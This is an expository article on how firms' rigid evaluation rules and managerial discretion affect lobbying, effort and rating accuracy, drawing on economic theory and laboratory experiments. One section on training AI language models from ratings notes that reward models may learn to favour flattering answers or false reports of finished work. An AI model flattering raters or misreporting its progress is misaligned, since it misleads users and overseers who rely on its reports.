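# Evidence from Firms on Rigid Evaluation Rules and Managerial Discretion

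## What rigid rules and managerial discretion mean in evaluating employees

A rigid evaluation rule fixes in advance some part of how a firm rates, pays or promotes its employees. Managerial discretion is a manager's freedom to make these decisions case by case. Many firms use both. For example, a manager may choose who gets a larger bonus while a union contract determines who is laid off first. One explanation for rigid rules is that employees who depend on a manager's judgment will spend time trying to sway it. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that an efficient organization therefore limits its decision makers' discretion, especially where a decision matters a great deal to the employees and little to the organization.

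Suppose Ruth supervises Anders, Bea and Carlos, who settle customer complaints for a gas utility, and has $9,000 in year-end bonuses to divide among them. She knows how many complaints each has closed, what she overheard on some calls, and what the three have told her. She did not see Anders spend afternoons teaching Carlos the billing software. To get a larger share, Carlos can settle more complaints or settle them better. He can also shift his hours to the customers Ruth asks about and let the others wait, praise her judgment and agree with her in meetings, or mark open complaints as closed. Any of these may raise his bonus, but only better work is sure to help the utility. Because the pool is fixed, any gain for Carlos comes out of Anders's and Bea's bonuses, which gives them a reason to protect their shares in the same ways.

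Experimenters use much the same arrangement. *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) and *On the Merit of Equal Pay* (Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, 2015) both study groups of three employees under one supervisor, who divides the rewards freely in some sessions.

### Judgment, influence and bias

Ruth's rating is a subjective evaluation because it rests on her judgment and nobody can check it against a formula. The utility could avoid this by paying a fixed sum per closed complaint, but firms that pay by formula often get behavior they did not want. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, describes how Sears paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics talked customers into repairs they did not need, and Sears dropped the plan in 1992. An employee's full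 contribution includes effects on co-workers and effects that appear only years later, and it is very hard to specify in advance how to measure these. People who know the work may still agree afterwards on roughly what someone contributed. Gibbons notes that investment banks can measure many of a trader's results every day, yet still pay a good part of the trader's compensation as a bonus set by judgment.

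Influence activity is effort that an employee spends on changing the evaluator's decision instead of doing the work under evaluation. The line between the two is not always clear. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier theory in separating a productive kind, such as extra effort on tasks that the evaluator can see, from a nonproductive kind, such as personal favors. When Carlos looks after the customers Ruth asks about, he does useful work, but the customers he leaves waiting lose out.

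Influence costs are the losses an organization suffers because employees lobby over its decisions. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), include several kinds of loss. Employees waste time and slant what they report, and managers who rely on the slanted reports make worse decisions. The organization also loses when it adopts a policy that it would not have wanted if nobody lobbied. For instance, it puts less qualified people in key positions, or valued employees quit because they can earn more elsewhere. The incentives and information lost under a rigid rule therefore also count as influence costs, and the rule is worthwhile only if it prevents greater losses from wasted time and bad decisions.

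Ratings also go wrong when nobody lobbies. Leniency bias means rating people higher than their performance deserves, and Loberg and colleagues attribute it to supervisors' wish to avoid giving bad news or causing conflict. Centrality bias means bunching ratings together so that good and bad performers look alike. Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, add a selfish motive for leniency, since high ratings for subordinates make their supervisor look effective. They also describe how a single act can produce both biases. If Ruth cannot face telling Carlos that he did badly and rates him average, his rating is too high and the three ratings are closer together. A rule might therefore remove Ruth's biases without making Carlos any less keen to flatter her, or the reverse.

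### Four rules for the same three employees

Suppose that Ruth, left to herself, would pay Anders $3,400, Bea $3,200 and Carlos $2,400.

A forced distribution fixes what share of employees must receive each rating. In the best-known case, General Electric required supervisors to rate 20 percent of employees as top performers, 70 percent as average and 10 percent as poor, so a group of ten had to include two top performers and one poor one, however well the ten had done. Ford's split was 10/80/10. Some firms fix only the percentages. Others also fix the bonus that goes with each rating, as Loberg and colleagues do in their experiments. Suppose the utility does both, and Ruth must name one top performer at $5,000, one average at $3,000 and one poor at $1,000. She can't give any two employees the same rating, but she still decides who gets which. Her superiors will see that Anders came first,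 but not whether he was far ahead or whether the whole team had an excellent year.

The forced distribution gives some employees a stronger reason to game their ratings. Ruth sees Anders and Bea as nearly level, so Bea could overtake Anders with a little flattery or by marking a couple of open complaints as closed. Overtaking him is worth $2,000 to Bea under the forced distribution, compared with $200 when Ruth divides the pool freely. Carlos is too far behind for small tricks to help him, so the temptation is strongest for employees near the border between two ratings. The rule also creates a reason for sabotage, which means lowering a colleague's measured performance in order to rank above that colleague. Anders might also stop teaching Carlos the software, which is not sabotage but would still hurt the utility.

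A calibration committee is a group of managers that reviews supervisors' proposed ratings and can change them. It addresses a problem Ruth cannot see on her own, which is that another supervisor might give a 3 for work she would rate a 4. Strategic Finance's *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process* describes the procedure at one multinational company. After supervisors propose ratings, the company groups similar employees into shared bonus pools and assigns each pool a committee, generally made up of managers one level above the supervisors. The committee members agree on what performance deserves each rating, review everyone in the pool, and raise or lower the ratings they think are wrong. Supervisors tell employees the result only after this review. Grabner and colleagues report that in professional service firms, the direct supervisors and their peers typically sit on the committee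 as well, and it decides on promotion and termination as well as pay.

The committee now has the final say on the ratings of Ruth's team, so discretion moves up a level rather than disappearing. The ratings may lose information that Ruth has but cannot document. She may have eventually learned about Anders's afternoons with Carlos, but managers who have never met Anders may give more weight to the number of complaints he closed. Attempts to influence ratings could fall or rise, because employees gain less from flattering Ruth if others can overrule her, but she can now lobby the committee herself.

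A seniority rule bases pay, promotion or layoffs on length of service. If the utility paid out its pool at $500 per year of service, Anders would get $1,000 for his two years, Bea $2,500 for her five, and Carlos $5,500 for his eleven. Neither Ruth nor anyone above her would have a say in the amounts, and performance would not count. The payouts differ widely, but nothing the three do or say this year can change those differences.

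In practice, seniority rules leave room for argument. The EEOC's *CM-616 Seniority Systems*, a manual for investigators at the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, separates benefits that simply grow with service, such as vacation, from those for which employees compete, such as promotion and protection from layoff. Who gets the competitive benefits depends heavily on which period of service the employer counts. In one of the manual's examples, an employee with six years in the maintenance department has better layoff protection than a colleague with four years in construction and two in maintenance. But the colleague wins the promotion, because promotion goes by time in the particular job and the colleague has ten months more. Contracts can also combine seniority with ability, which allows for judgment. Some systems are rigid in name only. In another example, a company set pay by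 an unwritten seniority system but exempted the owner's sister and son-in-law.

Pay compression means keeping pay differences between employees smaller than differences in their measured performance would suggest. The utility might allow Ruth to pay $3,100, $3,000 and $2,900, or order her to pay everyone the same. She can still rate employees as before, and her ratings may still guide training or promotion, but they can no longer affect pay much. This gives her less reason to find out who did well. From outside, compressed pay is easy to confuse with centrality bias, since both make good and poor performers look alike. The difference is that centrality bias comes from a supervisor bunching the ratings, while under pay compression the firm narrows pay even if the ratings differ widely.

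Seniority rules and pay compression both reduce how much an evaluator's opinion can change an employee's income, whereas a forced distribution restricts the ratings a supervisor can give and makes first place more valuable. Milgrom and Roberts noted that Japanese firms of their day combined lifetime employment for key decision makers, small wage differences within each age group, and promotion based largely on seniority. They interpreted this combination as a way of keeping stakes low, which let the firms consult employees widely without inviting much politicking. The firms themselves may have had quite different motives.

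### Lobbying, effort and information

A rule can change how much employees lobby (also called influence activity), how much effort they put into their work, and how much ratings and promotions reveal about who performs well. Researchers can often estimate effort from output, such as complaints settled, cards sorted, or attendance. They can judge how informative ratings and promotions are by checking whether ratings distinguish between people whose performance differs, or whether promoted employees go on to do well.

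Lobbying is the hardest of these to observe, for reasons de Janvry and colleagues give. People hide it because colleagues think badly of it. Even when it is visible, its purpose is uncertain, since an employee who brings the boss coffee may just be friendly, and one who stays late on the boss's favorite project may just be hardworking. Even an observer who could identify every instance would need some outside change in the incentive to lobby to work out how lobbying affects performance. Surveys help only a little. Corgnet and colleagues cite a survey in which as many as 60 percent of employees thought some involvement in office politics was necessary to get ahead, but that figure measures what people believe about their workplace.

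Researchers have found ways to measure employees' attempts to influence their evaluations, though with drawbacks. Corgnet and colleagues use a computerized workplace where employees can take an action that inflates the output their manager sees. The researchers can count these actions exactly, but this is a rather stylized kind of influence. De Janvry and colleagues study real civil servants, each with two supervisors, and infer influence from how the two assessments differ when the employee knows whose opinion will count. Many other studies record only effort or the quality of ratings. If output rises under a new rule, employees may be lobbying less, or they may just be working harder.

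### Other reasons for adopting the rules

Firms have many reasons for rigid rules that are unrelated to lobbying. According to the EEOC, most seniority systems in the United States result from negotiations between unions and employers. The labor economist Richard Freeman describes reducing wage dispersion as a main goal of union wage policy. Unions pursue it by seeking standard rates for a job, or automatic progression up a pay scale, instead of merit reviews. A union may also want to limit managers' discretion because managers could use it to pay workers less. Research by Massenkoff and Wilmers, reported by MIT Sloan, found that blue-collar workers' real wages fell by about 1 percent in the year after employers moved away from standardized rates.

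Fairness is another motive, though people disagree about what it requires. Loberg and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that employees who work separately expect rewards in proportion to their contributions, while members of a close team expect equal shares. By this theory, the utility might pay Anders, Bea and Carlos the same just to avoid conflict. Some evidence supports this approach. In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) found that unequal pay lowered output among Indian manufacturing workers who could not easily see how productive their coworkers were.

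The law also gives employers a reason to have a system and keep to it. It gives them less reason to prefer length of service over judgment, because it protects merit systems as well as seniority systems. Title VII of the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows different pay and conditions under a bona fide seniority or merit system, and the EEOC's manual instructs investigators to find no violation when a bona fide seniority system affects one group worse than another. The Equal Pay Act forbids employers to pay one sex less than the other for equal work but excepts payments under a seniority or merit system, as the U.S. Supreme Court (1981) set out in the Gunther case. Firms introduce forced distributions and calibration committees, by contrast, mainly to counter lenient, bunched or inconsistent ratings, all of which can arise without any lobbying.

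Two firms might have the same seniority clause, one because a union won it in bargaining and the other because its managers were tired of petitions from employees. The clause alone wouldn't show the reason. The fact that rigid rules are common is therefore weak evidence that they curb employees' influence on managers. Better evidence would include some record of the lobbying itself, and would compare either the periods before and after a rule change or similar employees with and without the rule.

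### How developers train an AI model on ratings

Developers of AI language models also depend on judgments that they cannot reduce to a formula. In the standard method, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person, the rater, marks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a rater would give, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm uses those scores as a reward signal, adjusting the first model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks the reward signal comes instead from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests, which is closer to paying the utility's staff per closed complaint. If raters tend to prefer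 answers that flatter them, or that report success on unfinished work, the reward model will probably learn to score such answers highly, and training will make them more common. This can happen even if the model does not intend to influence anyone.

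## What economic theory predicts about limiting discretion

Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, explain why Ruth cannot stop the lobbying merely by announcing that flattery and special pleading will not affect anyone's bonus. Managers depend on employees for much of what they know, and the employees who know most about a decision are often the people it will affect. When Carlos tells Ruth about a difficult customer, he may be giving her news she needs, building a case for his bonus, or both. Once she has heard it, ignoring it would often be a mistake. Carlos can anticipate this, so he prepares his case whatever she has announced.

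Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a firm that promises to promote its most productive worker. By the time the job opens up, the year's work is done, and the firm would rather promote whoever has the best training and credentials. Employees who foresee this shift effort from their current jobs to improving their credentials. The firm would gain by committing to its promise in advance, but it cannot do so while its managers can make exceptions. One solution is to remove their discretion over the promotion.

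### Which decisions need a rule

Milgrom traces employees' interest in these decisions to gaps in their contracts. If Carlos's contract compensated him for every change at work, or if he could easily move to an equally good job, he would not care which shift Ruth gave him. Contracts rarely provide such compensation, and changing jobs is hard, so he will spend time trying to get the shift he wants when the utility would rather he handled complaints. The time he spends depends on what he stands to gain, while the utility's gain from leaving the choice to Ruth depends on how much better she chooses than a rule would.

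Suppose one of the three must work Saturdays. This may matter a great deal to Carlos and hardly at all to the utility, as long as somebody answers the phone, so the utility would lose little by using a rotation or a seniority list. The employees might fight just as hard over who runs the emergency desk for gas leaks, but a poor choice there could be dangerous, so the utility should probably put up with some lobbying to get a good one. The year-end bonus is a harder case. Once the year is over, dividing the $9,000 only moves money among the three, which favors a rule. But how they expect Ruth to divide it affects how hard they work all year.

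A rule about who gets what is one defense. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, consider three others: limiting who has access to the decision maker and who takes part in the decision, changing the criteria to favor people who do well at productive work, and using direct financial incentives to get people to divide their effort as the organization wants. They show that an efficient organization always changes access and criteria first, and uses financial incentives only as a last resort. For Ruth, this might mean refusing to discuss bonuses with anyone in December, and filling the next senior post based on complaints settled instead of diplomas, before the utility changes anyone's pay. But she will miss some things she would have learned in December, and the best complaint handler may turn out to be a poor senior. A firm can also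 conceal whose opinion will count, which is the idea behind the model that de Janvry and colleagues test on civil servants.

### When to close the door

Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, analyzes when excluding people from decisions is worthwhile. In the model, two managers are affected by each other's decisions and disagree about what is best. For example, one wants a marketing campaign to stress the product's durability, and the other wants it to stress novelty. Neither knows what customers prefer. Both will see a signal, such as focus group results, and either can spend time slanting it beforehand, perhaps by rewording the questions.

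The manager who decides is not naive. She expects some slant and subtracts it. The slanting continues anyway, because if the other manager stopped, she would still subtract the usual amount and his case would look weaker than it really was. The amount of influence activity by a manager comes out as

influence = N × α × Δ × φ

where N is the number of decisions that the other manager controls, α is how much this manager cares about them, Δ is how far the two disagree, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the decision maker puts on the signal. Influence therefore rises with the quality of the information, since people have more reason to slant a signal that others rely on.

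Under a closed-door policy, the decision maker receives no signal that a manager could slant, so she relies on what she already knew. In Powell's model, the cost of influence activity rises with the square of its amount. Under an open-door policy, doubling the disagreement therefore doubles the amount of influence activity and quadruples its cost, without making the information more valuable. Closing the door is better when disagreement is wide, when the excluded manager cares a lot about the decision, and when the decision maker already knows enough to choose fairly well.

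A revised version of Powell's *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (2013) adds a case from IBM. In 1984 the company took decision-making power away from its personal-computer division. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, handling internal politics and getting approvals, and left many details to others at the division's offices in Boca Raton. IBM later changed its reporting lines, which reduced the scope for such politicking, but Powell blames the change for the loss of IBM's early lead in personal computers.

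Two of Powell's assumptions affect how far the result can be trusted. The first is that the decision maker corrects for the slant exactly, so lobbying wastes time but never leads to a worse decision. Milgrom and Roberts doubt that people can always do this. Their example is the U.S. Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending and cannot separate career ambition and rivalry between the services from real concern for national security. In such cases, allowing lobbying does more harm than Powell's model implies. The second assumption works in the other direction, because Powell leaves out any benefit of lobbying while admitting that someone who wants to persuade may first have to find useful facts.

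The same model gives a reason to be careful when comparing firms. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored manufacturing plants on eighteen management practices and found that firms with low scores sold less, earned less and were more likely to close. Some of the low-scoring practices are rigid ones. Powell points out that firms with a lot of internal disagreement will do badly under any policy and also have the most to gain from rigid practices. Rigid firms would then perform worse on average even if each had chosen correctly, and forcing them to abandon those practices would make them perform even worse. Powell grants that this argument fails if some managers adopted the practices by mistake.

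### An illustration: how closely should pay follow the rating?

A firm can also keep the manager's judgment but tie less pay to it. In a small invented example, an employee chooses an amount of work, e, and an amount of influence activity, i. Each unit of work is worth 1 to the firm, and influence is worth nothing. The evaluator sees only the total, e + i, and pay rises by b for each unit seen. Work costs the employee the equivalent of e²/2 in pay, so each extra unit is more tiring than the one before. Influence costs the equivalent of i²/(2k), where a larger k makes influence easier and k = 0 means it is impossible.

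The employee keeps adding work until the last unit costs as much as it pays. The last unit of work costs e and the last unit of influence costs i/k, and both pay b, so the employee chooses e = b and i = kb. The surplus, which is what the firm and the employee gain between them, is the value of the work minus the two costs. Pay drops out because it only passes from one to the other. This leaves

surplus = b − b²/2 − kb²/2 = b − (1 + k)b²/2

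which is highest at b = 1/(1 + k).

| Ease of influence (k) | Best b | Work | Influence | Surplus at best b | Surplus at b = 1 | Surplus at b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −1 | 0 |

A flat rule, b = 0, beats full incentives, b = 1, only when k exceeds 1, and it never beats the best compressed slope. However easy influence is, a small enough b produces work worth more than the two costs combined. With k = 3 and b = 0.01, for example, the work is worth 0.01 and the costs total 0.0002. The possibility of lobbying is therefore a reason to compress pay, but not enough to justify making it completely flat.

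A case for a fully rigid rule needs a further premise. The most natural one is that the manager cannot commit to ignoring lobbying. The best slope at k = 3 requires Ruth to pay out only a quarter of what she thinks she sees. If employees know that she will give in at the end of the year and pay for all of it, the choice is between b = 1 and b = 0, and the flat rule is better by a full unit. Another possible premise is that running the reviews costs more than 0.125, in which case the flat rule is better at k = 3 even against the best slope. Or the decision may have no effect on work, like the Saturday shift. Then only the cost of influence remains and the best b is zero, which is close to Milgrom's case for a rule.

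Changing b doesn't affect the mix of work and influence, which stays at k units of influence for every unit of work, but lowering k improves it. If Ruth could cut k from 3 to 1 by closing her door in December, the best attainable surplus would double. The table also illustrates a version of Powell's warning about comparing firms. When each firm has picked its best slope, the firms with the flattest pay have the most influence activity, because influence is easiest there. Someone who surveyed these firms might wrongly conclude that flat pay causes influence activity.

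### Favoritism and the check on supervisors

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, show that a firm may want rigid rules even if nobody lobbies. In their model a supervisor likes some subordinates more than others and enjoys being able to reward them. The firm has its own rough observation of each worker, and docks the supervisor's pay when a rating strays from it. The supervisor then misstates the rating by

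bias = (weight of the rating in pay) × (liking for the employee) ÷ (size of the penalty)

with a negative number for someone the supervisor dislikes. If the utility doubles the money riding on Ruth's ratings, it doubles her bias, so the ratings are least accurate when most depends on them. Prendergast and Topel cite a 1987 study by Bjerke and colleagues of supervisors in the U.S. Navy, who thought about what a high or low rating would lead to and adjusted it to get the outcome they wanted.

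Biased ratings make pay depend partly on luck, and employees want compensation for that risk. If the firm also uses the ratings to assign jobs, bias puts people in the wrong ones. The firm therefore gives the supervisor's opinion less weight than its accuracy would justify, and gives more to measures the supervisor cannot influence. For example, one economics department at a major American university granted tenure to anyone with six articles in refereed journals, including one in a top-five journal, and paid little attention to what senior colleagues thought of the work. The department reportedly adopted this practice in response to earlier favoritism.

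Using seniority also limits favoritism, but Prendergast and Topel note that seniority is unlikely to track effort. Their argument therefore supports counting settled complaints, where that count is informative, more than it supports counting years of service.

Prendergast and Topel's most surprising result is that favoritism can leave the case for discretion intact or even strengthen it. Supervisors value power, which makes the job more attractive to them. If the firm can set the right penalty for bias, and misplaced workers are not a concern, it should offer the same incentives as if favoritism did not exist. If misplacement does matter, it should give supervisors' reports even more weight. Rules become worthwhile only when something prevents the firm from setting the right penalty. For example, supervisors may dislike having their own pay at risk, or the firm may need the same penalty to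 make them observe their staff carefully. Prendergast and Topel mention a 1979 survey of grievance procedures at 128 firms, nearly half of which never overturned a supervisor's decision during the period covered. They read this as a possible sign that firms give supervisors too much authority.

When a calibration committee checks supervisors' ratings to limit favoritism, it also leads supervisors to bunch their ratings. Suppose Ruth saw Carlos do badly and knows that a committee will compare her rating with its own impression. What she saw may have been partly bad luck, so the committee has probably seen something closer to average. The safest rating is therefore higher than the one she believes in. For the same reason, if she saw Anders do well, she will mark him down a little. Bunching weakens the incentive to perform, and if the utility restores it by attaching more money to each rating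 point, it also raises the reward for favoritism. In an earlier version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel warned that monitoring supervisors directly can create "yes men".

### Promotions and narrower pay gaps

The utility could also stop paying discretionary bonuses and reward good work with promotions instead. Malcomson and Fairburn (2000), in *Performance, Promotion, and the Peter Principle*, argue that this makes managers harder to influence when nobody can verify performance. Managers have more to lose from a bad promotion than from a bad bonus. Ruth loses little if Carlos talks her into an undeserved bonus, because the money is the utility's, but if he talks her into an undeserved promotion, she may have to rely on him in a senior job.

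Rewarding good work with a promotion may put people in jobs where they are less useful to the firm. Malcomson and Fairburn find that promotions need not distort who does which job if employees do not mind risk. If employees do mind it, the firm may promote too many people, which they call the Peter Principle effect, or too few. Promotion also does not end influence activity, since the candidates in Milgrom and Roberts's model polish their credentials to win one. Whether lobbying falls on balance probably depends on how well the person deciding promotions can tell credentials from ability.

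Sabotage is a separate reason to narrow pay gaps, and it applies even if the manager has no weaknesses. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, examines the common claim among personnel managers that equal treatment prevents conflict among workers. He finds this far from obvious, since better workers may resent a compressed pay scale. But when pay depends on how employees compare with one another, compression reduces uncooperative behavior that damages the firm, so some compression within the comparison group is efficient. Under the utility's forced distribution, Anders gains $2,000 by staying ahead of Bea, which he can do by withholding a customer's file from her. If the three bonuses were $3,200, $3,000 and $2,800, he would gain only $200 and might not bother. Lazear's result applies to employees whom the firm compares with each other, so it gives no reason to narrow the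 gap between Anders and an engineer in another building.

### What a rule cannot take into account

The argument against limiting discretion is that managers know things no rule can include. Milgrom and Roberts themselves give several reasons why a contract can never cover everything. Nobody can foresee every situation, and it often takes less effort to deal with one when it comes up. Language is ambiguous, and a court can enforce only terms that depend on facts it can check. If a storm cuts off a hospital and Bea spends three days getting its supply restored, she will close almost no complaints that week. Ruth knows why, but Bea would still score badly under a formula based on closed complaints, and she would get no credit for the work under a seniority rule.

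A result by the economist Bengt Holmström, explained in Gibbons's survey, makes this argument precise. The best pay contract uses every performance measure that adds information about the employee's effort beyond what the other measures provide. By this standard, the utility should disregard Ruth's opinion only if it adds no such information to the complaint count. The result assumes that the quality of a measure stays the same however much pay depends on it, which is not true in the theories of influence and favoritism. Still, dropping this assumption usually justifies giving Ruth's opinion less weight rather than ignoring it. Prendergast and Topel find that pay should not depend on the supervisor's opinion at all in a special case where workers do not mind risk and the firm has a separate measure of their effort. Even then, the firm still uses the supervisor's ratings to place people in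 jobs.

Milgrom and Roberts describe a case in which a uniform pay standard hurt a company. The conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and meant to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston was used to giving key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to ensure "internal equity" in pay. Within a year Houston had lost 34 percent of its management, 25 percent of its explorationists and 19 percent of its production people. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have coveted Houston's pay, which would have made an exception expensive. They also say Tenneco's executives may simply have thought they could cut pay without consequences.

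Weak incentives may also have nothing to do with lobbying. Gibbons derives the best pay slope for an employee who dislikes risk and whose output depends partly on luck. With the same cost of work as in the illustration, the slope is 1/(1 + rσ²), where r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance due to luck. This has the same form as 1/(1 + k), so a firm where influence is easy and a firm where luck plays a large part could choose identical pay scales, and nobody could tell the two firms apart from the scales alone.

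### Predictions for the four rules

The theories lead to different predictions for each rule. Some predictions follow directly from the models, and others extend the models to rules they do not describe in detail.

| Rule | Lobbying | Effort | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced distribution | Rises among employees close to a border between ratings | Rises close to a border and falls far from one; employees help each other less | Ratings separate people more, but hide how far apart they are |
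| Calibration committee | Employees lobby their supervisors less; supervisors lobby the committee more | Shifts toward work that leaves a record | Supervisors' proposals bunch together when they expect a check |
| Seniority rule | Nearly disappears for the decisions that the rule covers | Falls, unless something else rewards it | Promotions stop showing who performs well |
| Pay compression | Falls | Falls along with lobbying, but so does sabotage | Ratings become more honest, though supervisors may look less closely |

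For forced distributions, it is useful to compare employees near the border between two ratings, like Bea, with others in the same firm, like Carlos. Larger gaps between the bonuses should widen the difference in the two groups' behavior and make sabotage more common.

The prediction about lobbying under a calibration committee rests on Powell's remark that giving a decision to an unbiased but uninformed person at headquarters may produce good decisions but also a lot of influence activity, because everyone with an interest now has someone to persuade. The bunching should be visible in the ratings supervisors propose, before the committee changes any. In the final ratings, it would be mixed with the committee's own corrections.

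A seniority rule may redirect lobbying to other decisions rather than eliminate it. If length of service decides promotions but managers still assign shifts, employees can be expected to lobby over shifts instead. Researchers who measure only lobbying over promotions would then overstate how much the rule reduced lobbying overall.

The prediction about pay compression is the most exact. In the illustration, halving b halves both work and lobbying. If lobbying fell but work did not, the example would be missing something important, such as employees using the hours they save on lobbying to do more work. Ratings could become more or less accurate, because Ruth would have less reason to play favorites and less reason to investigate.

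Risk and fairness could also explain compressed pay, so the best test is whether a rule helps more where influence is easier. In the illustration, switching from full incentives to flat pay loses 0.5 when influence is impossible and gains 1 when k = 3. If firms compressed pay only to shield employees from luck, the ease of influence would make no difference. Corgnet and colleagues test equal pay in the laboratory, both when employees can influence the manager and when they cannot.

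## Laboratory experiments on forced rankings, calibration and equal pay

Firms choose their own rating rules, so those with a given rule probably differ in other ways from those without it. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign groups to work with or without the rule, which makes its effect easier to isolate. They can also record things a manager never sees, such as how often an employee exaggerated. But a laboratory job is much simpler than a real one. Kampkötter and Sliwka (2015), in *The Complementary Use of Experiments and Field Data to Evaluate Management Practices*, recommend such experiments for separating one cause of behavior from another, but advise caution about drawing practical conclusions directly from them.

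### Forced rankings when people work alone

Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2010), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, tested a forced distribution on groups of three workers and one supervisor. Kampkötter and Sliwka describe the procedure. In each of eight rounds, the workers did a tedious task, and then everyone in the group learned each worker's output. The supervisor graded each worker from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Workers learned only their own grades, which determined their bonuses. Some supervisors could grade however they liked, while others had to differentiate between their workers.

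The 2010 working paper version of *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* reports that workers under the forced distribution produced about 8 percent more than those whose supervisors rated freely. The published version (2013) puts the gain at 6 to 12 percent. Supervisors in both groups knew exactly what each worker had produced, so the gain can't have come from better information. More likely, supervisors who rated freely gave ratings too similar to give anyone a strong reason to work harder. The working paper offers some support for this, because output also rose in later rounds when supervisors differentiated by choice. But those supervisors may have had more competitive workers to begin with.

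The gain was less clear among participants who had already worked under free grading. This matters because firms usually introduce forced distributions to employees who are used to milder ratings.

An experiment on lenient and severe ratings suggests one reason why such employees might react badly. *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) compares the mistake of denying a reward to someone who earned it with the mistake of giving one to someone who did not. Suppose Ruth offers a $100 bonus for good work. If she is lenient, people who work hard get it 90 percent of the time and people who slack off get it 30 percent of the time. If she is severe, the figures are 70 and 10 percent. Hard work raises the chance of a bonus by 60 points in both cases, so standard theory predicts that leniency and severity motivate people equally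 well.

Marchegiani and colleagues add the assumption that people compare what they get with what they expected, and that a disappointment hurts more than a pleasant surprise of the same size pleases. If p is the chance of the bonus, and a loss weighs λ times as much as a gain, the bonus is worth

value = $100 × [p − (λ − 1) × p × (1 − p)]

to the employee. With λ = 2, hard work under the lenient Ruth is worth $81 and slacking $9, a difference of $72. Under the severe Ruth the values are $49 and $1, and the difference is only $48. Someone who works hard for the severe Ruth expects a bonus and is often let down, which makes hard work less attractive.

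To test this, the researchers first paid participants for each unit of a task. They then asked whether participants would accept each of three contracts, which had accurate appraisal, lenient errors or severe errors. They drew one contract at random, and participants who had accepted it could do the task on those terms. As the model predicts, failing to reward deserving people reduced effort significantly more than rewarding undeserving people did.

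A forced distribution prevents managers from rating employees too leniently but can make them rate some too harshly. If Anders, Bea and Carlos all have a good year, Ruth must still rate one of them poor. The rule might therefore discourage employees even if it made ratings more accurate on average.

### Forced rankings in teams

Loberg and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether a forced distribution works as well when people depend on each other. Each involved 20 teams of three employees and one supervisor, all students at a German university, who worked together for ten rounds. Some supervisors could divide the bonus pool freely. The others had to give one employee two-thirds of it, another one-third, and the last nothing.

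In the first experiment, each employee sorted a pile of 45 cards alone. The cards had to form runs from nine to king, with the suits and the colors on the backs in a fixed order. In the second, the three employees sorted three such piles together, one after another. The supervisor watched in silence and earned more if they finished sooner.

In the third, employees answered questions such as what Brazil's population was in 2016. One employee knew that Brazil had 112 million more people than Egypt, another that Egypt had 49 million more than Spain, and another that Germany had 36 million more than Spain. All of them knew that Germany had 83 million people. To work out the answer, 208 million, they had to combine these facts in an online chat that the supervisor could not read.

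| Task | Measure | Free ratings | Forced distribution | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, alone | Seconds to finish | 313.9 | 273.9 | 0.006 |
| Cards, as a team | Seconds to finish | 395.2 | 471.6 | 0.040 |
| Predictions | Average error | 8.1% | 20.6% | 0.010 |
| Predictions | Words written per employee | 62.9 | 40.5 | 0.007 |
| Predictions | Task-relevant statements | 8.2 | 5.2 | 0.005 |
| Predictions | Informal statements | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.438 |

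A p-value of 0.040 means that, if the rule had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 4 of every 100 such experiments. The p-values in the table come from the researchers' more cautious test, which counts each team once instead of treating every round as separate evidence.

The forced distribution made people who worked alone about 13 percent faster without causing more mistakes, a gain similar to the one in the experiment by Berger and colleagues. It made teams about 19 percent slower. The difference was similar in all ten rounds of the card tasks, so getting used to an unfamiliar rule does not fully explain it.

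The prediction task shows more directly how the rule harmed teamwork. An employee who passed on a fact helped two rivals match his or her own answer, and even if all three answered perfectly, one of them had to go without a bonus. The supervisor earned more when the answers were accurate but could not see who had shared information, so could not reward it. Ruth has the same problem with the afternoons Anders spends teaching Carlos. Employees cut back mainly on statements that helped with the task. Small talk also fell, but that drop could be due to chance.

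Loberg and colleagues also asked employees to rate the fairness of their bonuses from 1 to 5. In both team experiments the average was 4.04 under free ratings and 3.22 under the forced distribution. Among people who worked alone it fell only from 3.62 to 3.28, which could be due to chance. Resentment might therefore explain some of the damage to teamwork, along with the financial incentive not to help a rival. Resentment seems the better explanation in the second experiment, since nobody could come first by slowing the team down. Employees may also have got in each other's way while trying to look busy in front of the supervisor, which would count as influence activity, but the researchers recorded only the time the team took.

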